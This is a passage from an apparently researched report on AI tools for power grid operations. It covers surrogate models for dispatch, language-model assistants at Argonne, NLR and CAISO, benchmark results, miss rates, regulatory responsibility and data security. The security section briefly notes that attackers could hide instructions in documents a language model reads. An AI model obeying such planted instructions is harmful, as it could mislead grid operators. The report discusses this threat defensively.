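Bhan and colleagues report larger gains, with a median of 7.6 times fewer solver steps on their 2,000-bus Texas grid and 3.3 times fewer on a 10,000-bus grid, but they found almost no gain on a 6,470-bus grid. Their problems appear to have been harder. Across their test grids, Ipopt typically needed 232.5 steps from an ordinary start, compared with 45 in Kemabonta and colleagues' South Carolina cases, so a good starting guess could save more steps. Ipopt also takes some steps to confirm an answer, with a median of 26 even when Bhan and colleagues started it at the exact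 solution.

Operators who can accept a slightly more expensive answer could have the solver look for the nearest dispatch that satisfies all the limits instead of the cheapest one. In a test on the 10,000-bus grid, this took 6.4 times fewer steps than the full problem, and the resulting dispatch cost 0.57% more. For a control room that needs a safe answer quickly, this seems a better use of the model than a warm start.

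Results on small grids are poor predictors of results on large ones. *LUMINA* (2026) scores how badly a trained model's dispatch breaks the grid's limits, adjusting for the network. The score rose from 0.17 on a 57-bus grid to 0.69 at 118 buses and 15.4 at 500, then stayed about the same at 2,000.

### Dispatch with a built-in check

Klamkin, Tanneau and Van Hentenryck (2025), in *Self-Certifying Primal-Dual Optimization Proxies for Large-Scale Batch Economic Dispatch*, found a way to identify poor answers without solving the problem again. They train two neural networks. One proposes a dispatch $\hat{x}$ with cost $\phi(\hat{x})$. The other proposes a solution $\hat{y}$ to the dual problem, a companion problem whose value $\psi(\hat{y})$ can never exceed the lowest possible cost $\phi^*$:

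$$\psi(\hat{y}) \le \phi^* \le \phi(\hat{x})$$

If the proposed dispatch costs $1,005,000 and the lower bound is $998,000, the dispatch is at most 0.7% too expensive, and an operator with a 1% tolerance can use it. If the bound is only $960,000, the dispatch might be up to 4.7% too expensive. It may still be within the tolerance, but the program can't prove that, so it sends the case to a conventional solver.

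The team tested this on 240,000 cases, equivalent to 10,000 versions of one day in hourly steps. On a 9,241-bus European grid, a well-tuned conventional solver would take about 12 minutes on 24 processor cores. The combined method was 925 times faster with a tolerance of 1%, which works out to under a second on one GPU. Tightening the tolerance to 0.5% reduced the speedup to 64 to 82 times, because the method sent many more cases to the solver.

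This approach suits decisions under uncertainty, which require calculating the cost of one plan in thousands of possible futures. It does not help an operator who needs a single dispatch every few minutes, because the conventional solver computes each one in less than a tenth of a second.

The certificate covers a simplified problem that leaves out the N-1 rule and uses the DC approximation, so it guarantees nothing about voltage. The dispatch always matches total demand and stays within the generators' limits, but it may overload lines at a high penalty. Because the cost includes this penalty, a tight tolerance also keeps the overloads small.

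The networks also take only demand as input, so they need retraining if the operator opens a line or starts another plant. Retraining takes 70 minutes for the European grid, nearly six times as long as the conventional solver needs for the whole batch. To compare switching plans, the team would have to train the networks on many grid layouts at once.

Each step of restoration changes the grid's layout, and ten switches can be closed in 3.6 million different orders. Researchers often use reinforcement learning to find a good order. A program tries many sequences in a simulator and receives a higher score for restoring more customers sooner. *Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Proximal Policy Optimization for Power Distribution System Restoration* (2025) divides the task among several learning agents. *Multi-agent Power Grid Restoration Under Uncertainty Considering Coupled Transportation-Power Networks*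 (2025) also includes the roads, because a tree that falls in a storm may block a crew's route as well as damage a power line.

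## Language-model assistants in the control room

To test a switching plan, an operator usually has to set up the calculation in specialised software and look up the matching procedure separately. A language-model assistant takes the question in ordinary words and does both jobs. In published tests, the strongest language models almost always run a simple, well-defined study correctly, but they do much worse when they must choose which cases to check. The clearest example of real use is at California's grid operator, where an assistant reviews requests for maintenance outages and people make the decisions.

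### From a question to an answer

Suppose an operator of the three-bus grid asks, "What happens if the line from bus 1 to bus 3 trips in the next hour?" The load at bus 3 is 75 MW now and is forecast to be 84 MW in an hour. Each line can carry 80 MW.

| Step | What the assistant does | Possible mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Interpret | Turns the question into a study: remove line 1–3 and test the loads expected over the next hour | Tests only the present load |
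| Fetch | Gets the latest state estimate, the forecast, the line ratings and the procedure for losing this line | Uses old readings or an old procedure |
| Calculate | Runs a power-flow program, which finds 75 MW on the remaining route now and 84 MW in an hour | Removes the wrong line |
| Check | Confirms that the program converged, supply matches demand and the data are recent | Accepts a result from a faulty grid model |
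| Explain | Reports that the remaining lines would be 4 MW over their rating within the hour, and quotes the procedure | Miscopies a number or leaves out a condition |

The mistake in the first row is hard to notice because the operator would read that the remaining lines carry 75 MW, which is within their rating. That is true at the moment but doesn't answer the question. A good reply therefore states which line, hours and loads the study covered.

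The numbers in an assistant's reply should come from the power-flow program, whose answers have to satisfy the power-flow equations. A language model predicts likely text, so it can write "48 MW" when the correct figure is "84 MW". *Grid-Mind* (2026) describes an assistant for connection studies that has three defences against invented numbers. The instructions to the language model forbid them, the software forces certain requests through a solver, and a final check compares the finished reply with the solver's results. The assistant passed 49 of its 56 test scenarios.

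An assistant can also test its own advice. Alex Anderson of PNNL described agents that rerun the contingency analysis with the recommended action in place, according to Khuhro's *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, an account of a panel at a July 2026 engineering conference. If the advice in the example were to discharge a 10 MW battery at bus 3, the second run would show 74 MW on the remaining lines, within their rating. SwiftFlow-EMT's assistant for planners would similarly rely on a simulation for the physics.

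### Argonne's GridMind

Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois has built a prototype called GridMind (a different system from Grid-Mind). *GridMind* (Jin, Kim and Kwon, 2025) describes two specialised agents, one for finding the cheapest dispatch and one for N-1 analysis. The agents share a record of the grid and every change to it, so an operator can raise the load at one bus and then ask for the worst contingencies without setting up the case again.

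Argonne National Laboratory's *GridMind* mentions another agent, which uses weather forecasts to simulate hurricanes and find equipment that could fail. The research supports ModCon, the Genesis Mission's consortium for foundation models. Kibaek Kim, one of GridMind's developers, says it "doesn't replace operators".

Jin and colleagues tested six language models: GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, GPT-5 Nano, o3 and o4-mini from OpenAI, and Claude 4 Sonnet from Anthropic. The test grids had between 14 and 300 buses. On the 118-bus grid, all six models solved the dispatch problem every time. The team appears to have run each model five times, for a total of 30 runs, and even with no failures in 30 runs, the true failure rate could be nearly 10%.

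In the contingency test, six models had to identify the five most critical lines on the same grid. Five models gave identical lists and a maximum overload of 137%. GPT-5 Mini's list differed by one line, and it reported a maximum overload of 165%. Jin and colleagues suggest that it may have found stress the others missed. But all six models used the same solver, so the difference must lie in which outages they examined or how they ranked them. A short script could rank all 186 outages by a fixed rule and produce the same list every time.

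The paper also includes logs of two sessions on this grid, but they don't match the results table. The logs show no overloads after any outage, and before any outage the busiest line carries only 3.97% of its limit. The 137% must come from a different set-up or a different measure. The line limits in the logged sessions are so far above the actual flows that an outage could hardly have caused an overload.

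The same logs show 4,242 MW of load and only 3,868 MW of generation, a gap of 374 MW. The gap is probably a bookkeeping error. The log counts 53 generators, but the paper's description of the grid lists 54, so the total probably leaves out the slack generator, which supplies whatever the others do not. GridMind's automatic check scored the solution 7.2 out of 10 and passed it, but the language model's reply pointed out the gap and advised the user to look into it before relying on the results. A number taken directly from a tool can therefore still be misleading if the code that adds up the results is wrong.

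The dispatch session took 33 seconds, of which the solver used about 3.5 and the language model used most of the rest. That is fast enough for an operator who has 30 minutes to make the grid secure again after a failure.

### eGridGPT and floods of alarms

The National Laboratory of the Rockies (NLR) is designing an assistant called eGridGPT, which combines a language model with a digital twin of the grid and advanced displays. Kroposki's *Generative AI for Grid Operations* bases the design on a theory that experienced people decide quickly by recognising a situation as similar to an earlier one and imagining how the usual response would turn out before they act. eGridGPT would help find the similar case and simulate the response. One intended use is outage studies that run 1,000 scenarios in 30 minutes.

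Another is alarms. Operators can receive 1,000 an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds, and many of them may have the same cause. NLR's SCADA Enhanced Alarm Intelligence Tool (SEA-IT) is meant to sort them by location, priority and the time left to act. Kroposki illustrates it with an operator who asks the tool to check the alarms and run simulations:

1. The tool searches the alarm database and the operating instructions, and adds what it finds to the language model's prompt.
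2. It reports that many substations' lines appear to be down and no measurements are arriving, and offers to restart the data link.
3. It reports overloaded lines and offers to rerun the power flow.
4. It reports falling frequency and offers to change the generators' output.
5. It forecasts higher demand in two hours, warns of a possible energy emergency and brings up the procedure for one.

The operator answers yes or no to each offer in steps 2 to 4. The order matters because an operator who approved the new dispatch before restoring the data link would be acting without measurements, and the overloads might not be real.

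Summarising alarms can also hide a serious fault. If 990 alarms came from a storm-damaged substation and ten from an overheating transformer somewhere else, a summary that mentioned only the storm would be accurate for 99% of the alarms but would leave out the transformer. The display could guard against this by listing every alarm the summary doesn't explain.

Kroposki gives no error rates for eGridGPT or SEA-IT. The laboratory wants the language model to run on the utility's premises, even on a laptop, because, he says, security standards do not currently allow cloud services for this work. That rules out many of the strongest models, which companies offer only over the internet.

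NLR is also developing agents that prepare studies for planners, run the laboratory's grid models, and check and summarise the results. People still have to review the assumptions and approve the decisions.

### Outage requests in California

The California Independent System Operator (CAISO) has gone further than the laboratories by putting an assistant into daily use. The assistant reviews outage requests, which companies file to take a line or power plant out of service for maintenance. Each outage weakens the grid, so a request that lists the wrong line or hours can invalidate the studies that depend on it.

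CAISO is also the reliability coordinator for much of the West. In that role it receives more than 500 new outage requests for generators and 200 for transmission every day, according to Khuhro, a senior vice-president at OATI, which built the tool with CAISO. Reviewing them takes about 40 hours of staff time for each day of outages, or roughly 3.4 minutes per request.

OATI's tool, Genie, has several agents. One reviews the next day's outage requests overnight. It checks how CAISO's grid model represents each outage and how the outage might affect the market, compares it with past outages, and searches the notes for keywords. Another answers questions about procedures and cites its sources. A third monitors critical outages and alerts staff when conditions change.

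In CAISO's own account, *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*, Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan describe the software at the pilot stage. They give the sample request "Show maintenance request that could limit Path 66 tomorrow". The software searches past requests, procedures and public price data, and the language model writes an answer from the results. They describe the advice as optional and expect faster reviews, but report no measured saving.

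CAISO introduced the tool in stages because "AI systems can hallucinate", one of the people involved told Latitude Media (*Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot*). OATI's engineers first wrote artificial test cases, and by July 2025 operators were testing four agents one at a time. At the end of 2025, CAISO's chief executive still called the tool a pilot (Mainzer 2025, *California ISO 2025 year in review*). By July 2026 it was in regular use.

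OATI says the tool cut daily outage processing from six hours to 30 minutes. Khuhro reports different figures from CAISO's talk at the July panel, where the tool was said to analyse more than 500 requests in under eight minutes each night. That is computing time only, since the tool runs before reviewers start work. The 30 minutes can't include a careful human review of every request, because a person would have only 3.6 seconds for each of 500. The six hours can't be the whole old workload either, if the teams together spend 40 hours.

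If staff save five and a half hours out of 40, the saving would be about 14%, which is worthwhile but far less than the 92% in OATI's comparison. It could be larger if the overnight report also speeds up the other reviews. CAISO could settle this by publishing total staff hours per request before and after, along with the number of errors that reached the real-time market or the control room.

Khuhro reports that finding a procedure or a substation diagram now takes seconds instead of minutes. This may be the safest use of the tool, since the reviewer sees the original document and can tell at once if it is the wrong one.

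### Benchmarks from 2026

Assistants have become very reliable on relatively simple tasks. *AgentiGrid* (2026) tested an assistant that runs both power-flow and transient studies, using four language models. In all 120 sessions, it issued the correct commands and matched the results of a human engineer, who had already designed the study.

*Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (Trashchenkov, 2026) covers a wider range of work, with 41 kinds of task that include setting relays, scheduling batteries and locating faults. A program scores each answer by recalculating the physics and ignores the written explanation. On new cases, GPT-5.5 averaged 0.995 out of 1, Cursor's Composer 2.5 scored 1.000 and a free version of DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 0.973. The tests also revealed an error in the scoring program, which had wrongly rejected the section of line that all three models identified as faulty.

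Other models that a utility might choose for cost or privacy did worse on the public cases. With the same agent software, OpenCode, Kimi K2.5 scored 0.93, GLM-4.6 0.78, Claude Haiku 4.5 0.71 and Qwen3-Coder-Next 0.66. Their mistakes included a fault current a thousand times too small and battery schedules that broke the charging limits. GLM-4.6 fell to 0.44 with different agent software, so a utility has to test the model and its software together. These results are relevant to NLR's plan for a model that fits on a laptop.

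The tasks in Trashchenkov's benchmark are small and self-contained, but an operator's question may require searching thousands of records. *PowerBench* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 300 questions about 761 artificial pieces of equipment. The best of nine models, GPT-5.6 Sol, got 74.2% of the questions completely right, ahead of GLM-5.3 with 63.3%. The others were versions of Doubao, DeepSeek, Gemini, Kimi, MiniMax, Qwen and Llama.

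Most of the stronger models did well on questions about one device. Comparing several devices was much harder, and GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell to 48.7%. Kimi K3 scored 2.7%, although it had retrieved about two-thirds of the evidence it needed and 97% of its tool calls had worked. Better document search alone would not have fixed that, because many of the errors came in the calculations and comparisons after retrieval. The models had only five minutes and 50 tool calls per question, so a planner who gave them more time might get better answers.

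*PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti et al., 2026) tested language models on a search problem. A 39-bus grid has 1,035 possible pairs of line failures. Each model could simulate 80 pairs and had to report the 20 worst. The table compares the models with two simple methods that were also limited to 80 simulations.

| Method | Share of the 20 worst pairs found and reported |
|---|---|
| Test the pairs whose lines carry the most load | 52% |
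| GPT-5.5 | 30% |
| Qwen3.5 | 8% |
| Random choice | 8% |
| Command-R | 2% |
| Mistral-Nemo | 1% |

The language models could have matched the winning rule, since one of their tools ranked pairs by load. Command-R found 13% of the worst pairs but submitted a report in only one of eight trials. GPT-5.5's results varied widely between trials.

On a grid this small, operators don't need to choose which pairs to check, because conventional software running at PJM's pace would check all 1,035 in about ten seconds. They do need to choose on a grid the size of the Western one, which has about 40 million pairs, and a tested screening rule is a safer way to do that than a language model's judgement. The language model can still start the screening program and explain the results.

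### Errors that are easy to believe

Mylonas and colleagues use the term "false-safe" for an unsupported conclusion that a dangerous case is secure. Such a conclusion, like an overload missed by a surrogate model, gives the operator no reason to look further. An assistant that has tested 80 pairs and found no overload should report that result, not say that the grid is safe.

Anderson told the July panel that language models also make up types of data that don't exist and sometimes write a database query in the wrong language. A query that runs but returns the wrong equipment is more harmful than one that fails outright, because the solver then produces a correct answer for the wrong line. PNNL's remedy is to give every tool the same standard vocabulary for grid equipment, the Common Information Model, so that software can reject a name that isn't in it.

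Outdated information causes similar problems. An assistant that retrieves last year's version of a procedure can quote and cite it accurately and still give bad advice, and the citation may make the operator more confident in that advice. Utilities can reduce this risk by removing replaced procedures from the search and showing the date of each procedure. Records of past outages are harder to handle. Genie draws on 30 years of grid data, according to OATI, and an outage that was harmless in 2005 may be dangerous now that a data centre has connected nearby. The old record is still correct, so detecting the danger requires a new power-flow study rather than a version check.

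All these tools rely on a person to catch what the software misses, and this protection weakens as the software improves. Suppose 20 of CAISO's 700 daily requests contain a serious error and the tool flags 19 of them. Reviewers who read every request can still find the last one. If they come to trust the tool after months of good results and open only the flagged requests, they will miss about one serious error a day. Auditors in New York have already warned of a "growing dependency" on AI at the state's utilities, according to a headline in Utility Dive.

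Kroposki says operators most need help during abnormal conditions, when they also have the least time to check an assistant's answer. The best evidence for these assistants so far comes from simple test tasks and next-day paperwork, not emergencies. An operator who has used an assistant every day for routine questions may also be less practiced at working out the answer alone.

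## Testing the tools, protecting the data and keeping operators responsible

A utility that follows bad advice from an AI tool is still responsible for the result under NERC's reliability standards. It therefore needs to know how often the tool misses dangerous cases, which the average error doesn't show. Rechecking flagged cases with a conventional solver removes most of an AI surrogate's speed advantage and doesn't find the cases the surrogate missed. NERC and FERC have both spoken well of new software, but neither appears to have written a rule specifically for AI in real-time operation.

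### Missed violations and false alarms

Suppose the load at bus 3 of the three-bus grid is 81 MW when the direct line fails. The lines through bus 2 then carry 81 MW, 1 MW over their rating. A surrogate's estimate of 79 MW is off by only 2.5%, but it makes the grid look safe. An estimate of 85 MW has twice the error but leads to the right decision because it shows the overload.

The 79 MW estimate is an example of a missed violation, where the model labels a case safe although it breaks a limit. A false alarm is a safe case that the model flags. In the hypothetical example below, a surrogate screens a million cases, 10,000 of which break a limit.

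| | Surrogate flags the case | Surrogate passes the case |
|---|---|---|
| Limit broken | 9,900 | 100 (missed violations) |
| Limit respected | 10,100 (false alarms) | 979,900 |

The surrogate is right in 98.98% of cases, but a useless model that passed every case would be right in 99%. It is more informative to report that the surrogate finds 99% of the violations and that just under half of the cases it flags are real violations. The size of the missed overloads also matters, because a line at 81 MW is in much less danger than one at 120 MW.

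An engineer can reduce the misses by flagging cases a little below the limit. If the surrogate's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 MW, flagging only estimates above an 80 MW limit misses a true flow of 81 MW about 16% of the time. Flagging every estimate above 78 MW cuts that to about 0.1%, but adds false alarms for flows between 78 and 80 MW. GENCO's voltage errors grew far larger under heavy demand, so a margin based on ordinary cases could be far too narrow in those conditions.

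Some models give the probability of an overload instead of a flow. Such a model is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often overloads happen. Of 10,000 cases that it gives a 1% chance, about 100 should be overloads. If 400 are, an engineer who rechecks only cases above 2% would skip a group with a true risk of 4%. Good calibration is not enough, because a model that gave all million cases in the table a 1% chance would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't separate dangerous cases from safe ones.

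Results on familiar cases can also mislead. If the training data include 2 p.m. on a July day and the test includes 3 p.m. that day, the two cases are nearly identical. A stricter test keeps a whole season, a major storm or every case with a new line out of the training data and tests the model on those. Panellists at the July 2026 engineering conference recommended comparing AI tools with classical methods and validating them separately for each use and each balancing authority. Khuhro, whose company sells such tools, writes that "calibration has to be earned, not presumed", but he gives no miss rate for its own product.

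MISO, the Midwestern grid operator, has a model that combines demand forecasts from several vendors, weighting each one hour by hour according to its past errors. In a test on historical data, the model beat the best single vendor, according to FERC's *Supplemental Notice of Technical Conference on Increasing Market and Planning Efficiency* (2026). But the test covered only a limited period, which may have included very little extreme weather. MISO most needs help in such weather, when it now adjusts the forecast according to its own assessment of the risk.

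### What rechecking costs

Suppose a conventional solver takes one second per case and a surrogate takes one millisecond. For a million cases, the solver needs a million seconds, or 11.6 days, while the surrogate needs 1,000 seconds. If the surrogate flags 2% of the cases and the engineer runs those through the solver, that adds 20,000 seconds. The total is then 21,000 seconds, or just under six hours, so the process is about 48 times faster than the solver alone, compared with 1,000 times faster if no cases went to the solver.

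In general, if the surrogate is $k$ times faster than the solver and a share $r$ of the cases goes back, the overall gain is

$$\text{gain} = \frac{1}{1/k + r}$$

| Share of cases rechecked | Gain with a 1,000-fold faster surrogate |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 500 |
| 1% | 91 |
| 2% | 48 |
| 5% | 20 |
| 10% | 10 |

With 2% of cases going back, the gain cannot exceed 50, so making the surrogate ten times faster would raise it only from 47.6 to 49.8. Halving the false alarms in the earlier example would raise it to about 63, because fewer cases would go back. A developer would therefore do better to improve the accuracy.

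Rechecking clears up the 10,100 false alarms but finds none of the 100 missed violations, because nobody sends those cases to the solver. To look for them, an engineer could recheck a random sample of the cases that the surrogate passed. A sample of 30,000 would contain about three missed violations. If it contained none, the engineer could be about 95% confident that fewer than one passed case in 10,000 was a violation, which would still allow up to 98 missed violations. Rechecking the sample takes 30,000 seconds and cuts the overall gain in speed to a factor of about 20. A utility should repeat this check whenever the grid or the model changes substantially, but wouldn't need to on every run.

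If a surrogate estimates all the voltages and angles, the engineer can check its results with less computation by calculating the mismatch. In the example, 79 MW reaches bus 3, where the load is 81 MW, so the engineer would detect the error from the 2 MW mismatch. The engineer could send every case with a large mismatch to the solver, whether or not the surrogate flagged it. But GENCO's mismatch averages about 1 MW per bus on a 2,000-bus grid, so a threshold low enough to catch a 2 MW error could send a large share of the cases to the solver.

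### Who answers for a decision

NERC's standards apply to registered entities, which FERC describes as the users, owners and operators of the bulk power system that are responsible for particular reliability functions. A transmission operator, for example, is responsible for the half-hourly real-time assessments. NERC also requires certified operators at the real-time desks. A program can't hold a registration or a certificate, so if an AI assistant recommends opening the wrong line and an operator agrees, the utility answers to NERC. The utility may have a contract claim against the software company, but it is still responsible for meeting the standards.

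Schlottmann writes in *Integrating AI into Compliance Programs* that AI does not change the basic obligations of registered entities, though it may change how they gather and review evidence. NERC's Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) security standards set the results a utility must achieve and let it choose the technology. A utility can therefore use AI, but it has no ready-made way to show an auditor that a tool is safe. At a minimum, it would need to record the data the tool received, the model version, the recommendation and who approved it.

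Such records are useful only if the utility can reproduce the answer. The July panel advised against continuously retraining a model on the live grid. If a model changed every night, an engineer investigating a mistake a month later might no longer have the version that made it.

NERC's main statement on AI in operations, *Comments of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation*, concentrates on the benefits for reliability. NERC wrote it for DOE after a 2023 executive order on AI. Schlottmann adds that NERC promised to monitor the risks, including the extra demand for electricity.

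FERC has paid more attention to AI as a source of electricity demand than as a tool for operating the grid. FERC's *Third Supplemental Notice of Reliability Technical Conference* (2025), the agenda for its October 2025 meeting, mentions AI only in a question about data centres whose consumption changes rapidly. FERC went further in its June 2026 notice, asking how real-time analytics, digital twins and software for choosing switching plans were changing the way operators find spare capacity, and whether demand forecasts should show their range of uncertainty. In FERC's *Open Letter to Technical Conference Participants* (2026), a commissioner predicted that work on grid software "will yield significant improvements and greater efficiencies".

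An agenda and a welcoming letter do not commit FERC to any action. Its next reliability conference, on 21 October 2026, returned to data-centre demand, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM, FERC Focus on Large Load Challenges at Tech Conference* (2026). Utilities that want to use AI in real time therefore have to work from general standards.

### From offline study to advice

A cautious utility would introduce a tool in three stages.

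| Stage | Who uses the output | What the utility can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Offline study | Engineers, with past or simulated cases | How often the tool misses violations or raises false alarms |
| Shadow running | Engineers, with live data, while operators work without it | How the tool copes with late, missing or wrong readings |
| Advice | Operators, who can reject it | Whether decisions improve, and how often operators overrule the tool |

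California's grid operator already uses an outage assistant to advise reviewers, but its foundation model for forecasting spare capacity across the West is still at the first stage, and staff are comparing it with classical methods. Conventional software has to pass through the same stages. For example, New York's grid operator has reported simulation results for a program it is developing to recommend starting extra power plants after the day-ahead market has closed.

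The National Laboratory of the Rockies proposes a step between simulation and a real control room. Kroposki says the lab's ARIES research platform can connect AI running in a virtual environment to physical equipment and real-world data. That could reveal a delay or a faulty signal before a utility has to deal with it.

Shadow running can't establish a low miss rate, because serious events are too rare. Suppose a region has six dangerous overloads a year and the tool catches all six. At 95% confidence, its true miss rate could still be as high as 39%. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 events without a miss, or 50 years. The utility therefore has to measure misses on simulated cases and use the live trial mainly to find problems with the data.

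In the panel's experience, getting a model 80% of the way to usefulness is easy, and most of the work lies in the rest. A nine-month Genesis project could finish a convincing offline study but would have little time for a shadow run covering both a summer and a winter peak.

Specialists disagree about a possible fourth stage, in which software acts by itself. Kroposki lists automation, "especially in emergency condition", among the functions of a future control room. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for the power industry, wants people to keep manual control. Automatic relays already disconnect customers faster than any person could, but they follow fixed rules that engineers have tested. A model is trained on few real emergencies, so its behaviour in one is much harder to predict.

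### Keeping grid data confidential

Utilities have both commercial and security reasons to keep data such as plant costs and outage plans secret. NERC's standards require utilities to protect information about their grid control systems and control who can access it. Texas RE's *Grid Transformation*, guidance from the body that oversees compliance in Texas, advises utilities to reassess these protections when they adopt new technology.

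A revised standard has permitted utilities to keep protected information in the cloud since 1 January 2024, according to Energy Central's *The power industry needs a new path to the cloud*, so Kroposki's statement that the rules allow no cloud service is too broad. Few utilities do so, however, and the rules for control systems still assume that the equipment is on site. PNNL told the July panel that it knew of demonstrated ways to build cloud-based control-room applications that comply with the standards. But a demonstration is far from routine use, and laboratories are still designing tools to work around the restrictions. *Control Room of the Future* (Choi, 2026), for example, describes an alarm tool, SEA-IT, that runs its AI model on local computers.

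NERC has been slow to change the rules. Its drafting team spent the first eight months of 2025 trying to fit cloud services into the existing standards but gave up because that required too many changes, according to WECC's *Project 2023-09 Risk Management for Third-party Cloud Services*. The team now proposes a separate "100-series" of standards, which Morgan Lewis' *Rethinking CIP Compliance for Cloud and Emerging Technologies* (2026) describes as a more flexible parallel framework. NERC has made the project a high priority, but it was still collecting informal comments in August 2026.

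Developers can get around the restrictions by using artificial data. They can publish an invented grid freely, and most published tests use one. But invented grids tend to lack the wrong ratings and missing readings found in a real utility's data. GENCO did poorly on Hydro-Québec's grid until its developers added real snapshots.

Artificial cases made from a real network can also reveal the original. If a program varies the demand but keeps the layout, every published case shows which substations are connected. Randomly changing the lines' properties may not hide their true values either. For example, if the program multiplied a line's reactance by a new random factor between 0.8 and 1.2 in each case, averaging 10,000 cases would reveal the true value to within about 0.1%.

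*Federated learning* works in rounds. A coordinator sends the same model to several utilities, each trains it on its own data, and they send back the adjusted parameters instead of the data. The coordinator averages these and sends out the new version for another round:

$$w_{\text{new}} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_k$$

Here $w_k$ is a parameter from utility $k$, $n_k$ is its number of training cases, and $n$ is the total for all $K$ utilities. If three utilities with 1,000, 3,000 and 6,000 cases return values of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5, the new value is 0.44. The smallest utility has a tenth of the weight, so the shared model may work poorly on its grid, and that utility may need to fine-tune its own copy.

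Before the Genesis awards, NLR took part in a project that used federated learning with utilities and industry to protect sensitive data. This method reduces the risk of exposure, but the model parameters each utility returns can still reveal something about its data. Adding random noise to the parameters helps hide that information. Averaging across four equally weighted utilities halves the noise, and averaging across 100 cuts it to a tenth. A group of a few utilities therefore has to accept either weaker protection or a less accurate model.

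The finished model may also need protection, which federated learning does not provide. An attacker could use a good surrogate of a real grid as easily as a planner could to estimate which pair of failures would cause the worst overload.

### Connecting AI to operating systems

An AI tool gives attackers new ways to interfere with a grid. They could feed the tool false readings, hide instructions in a document that a language model will read, or tamper with a supplier's update. Poor data can do similar damage without an attack. PNNL warned the July panel that stale or badly managed data lead to invalid answers and could contribute to cascading failures.

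The possible harm depends largely on what the tool can do. It can mislead an operator even if it only reads data, and if it can send commands to switches, it could cut off customers directly. A utility can limit the danger by giving the tool a one-way copy of the data, keeping commands in a separate system and testing each recommendation with independent software. Operators also need to be able to work without the tool, since they may have to shut it down during an attack.

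The industry doesn't rank attacks on AI among its most urgent problems. *CIP Roadmap* (Buchanan, 2026) reports a NERC survey in which they came 18th of 21 security risks, just ahead of stolen grid information. Supply-chain attacks came first and breaches of cloud systems eighth. The ranking is only a rough guide, because the survey had just 88 responses, the scores were close together, and 43 respondents showed signs of fatigue with the long list. The categories also overlap. Utilities usually buy their AI software, so an attack on the supplier would count as a supply-chain attack.

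Several recommendations on Buchanan's slides would help, such as stronger log-in checks for remote access and better ways to verify vendors' security claims, although none is specifically about AI. Soo Jin Kim, a NERC vice president quoted by the American Public Power Association, warned that a growing share of grid technology falls outside the standards for medium- and high-impact systems. An AI tool at a small utility may therefore face weaker requirements than the same tool at PJM.

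### Caution and the cost of delay

In *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), PJM expects that AI's potential "will not be fully realized overnight" and lists five things needed to use it successfully. In *Integration of Artificial Intelligence in the Electricity System* (2026), which announces an October 2026 workshop, the National Academies call safe and reliable integration "paramount".

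ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, puts more weight on the benefits. Its *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) argues that machine learning can help operators make faster, better-informed decisions at critical moments. EPRI's Vikas Singhvi told the July panel that operators now face more data and more unfamiliar conditions, often with less experience.

The grid also has less spare capacity than it did. Unusually hot weather on 12–14 October 2026 contributed to emergency procedures at PJM while plants and lines were out of service for maintenance. "Two to three years ago, we would not have seen that," Christopher Pilong of PJM told FERC. Data centres draw nearly constant power, which leaves fewer weeks of low demand for repairs. A tool that found safer maintenance schedules could help soon, although Pilong's answer was "getting things built".

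Whether delay is the greater risk depends on what the AI would replace. In the 21,000 seconds that the surrogate and its rechecks take, the solver alone could test 21,000 of the million cases. If those cases were chosen at random, they would include about 210 of the 10,000 violations, while the surrogate finds 9,900. An experienced engineer would choose better than at random, but would have to choose extremely well to match the surrogate. A planner who now leaves most cases untested would therefore overlook far more violations while waiting for a surrogate that never misses than by using this one.

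In a control room where conventional software already tests thousands of contingencies a minute, however, replacing that software with a surrogate would save little time and miss some problems that the software catches. Operators could keep the existing check and use the surrogate for cases they don't test today, such as pairs of failures over the next few hours. They would lose some of the benefit if they reduced the grid's safety margins because the surrogate found no problems.
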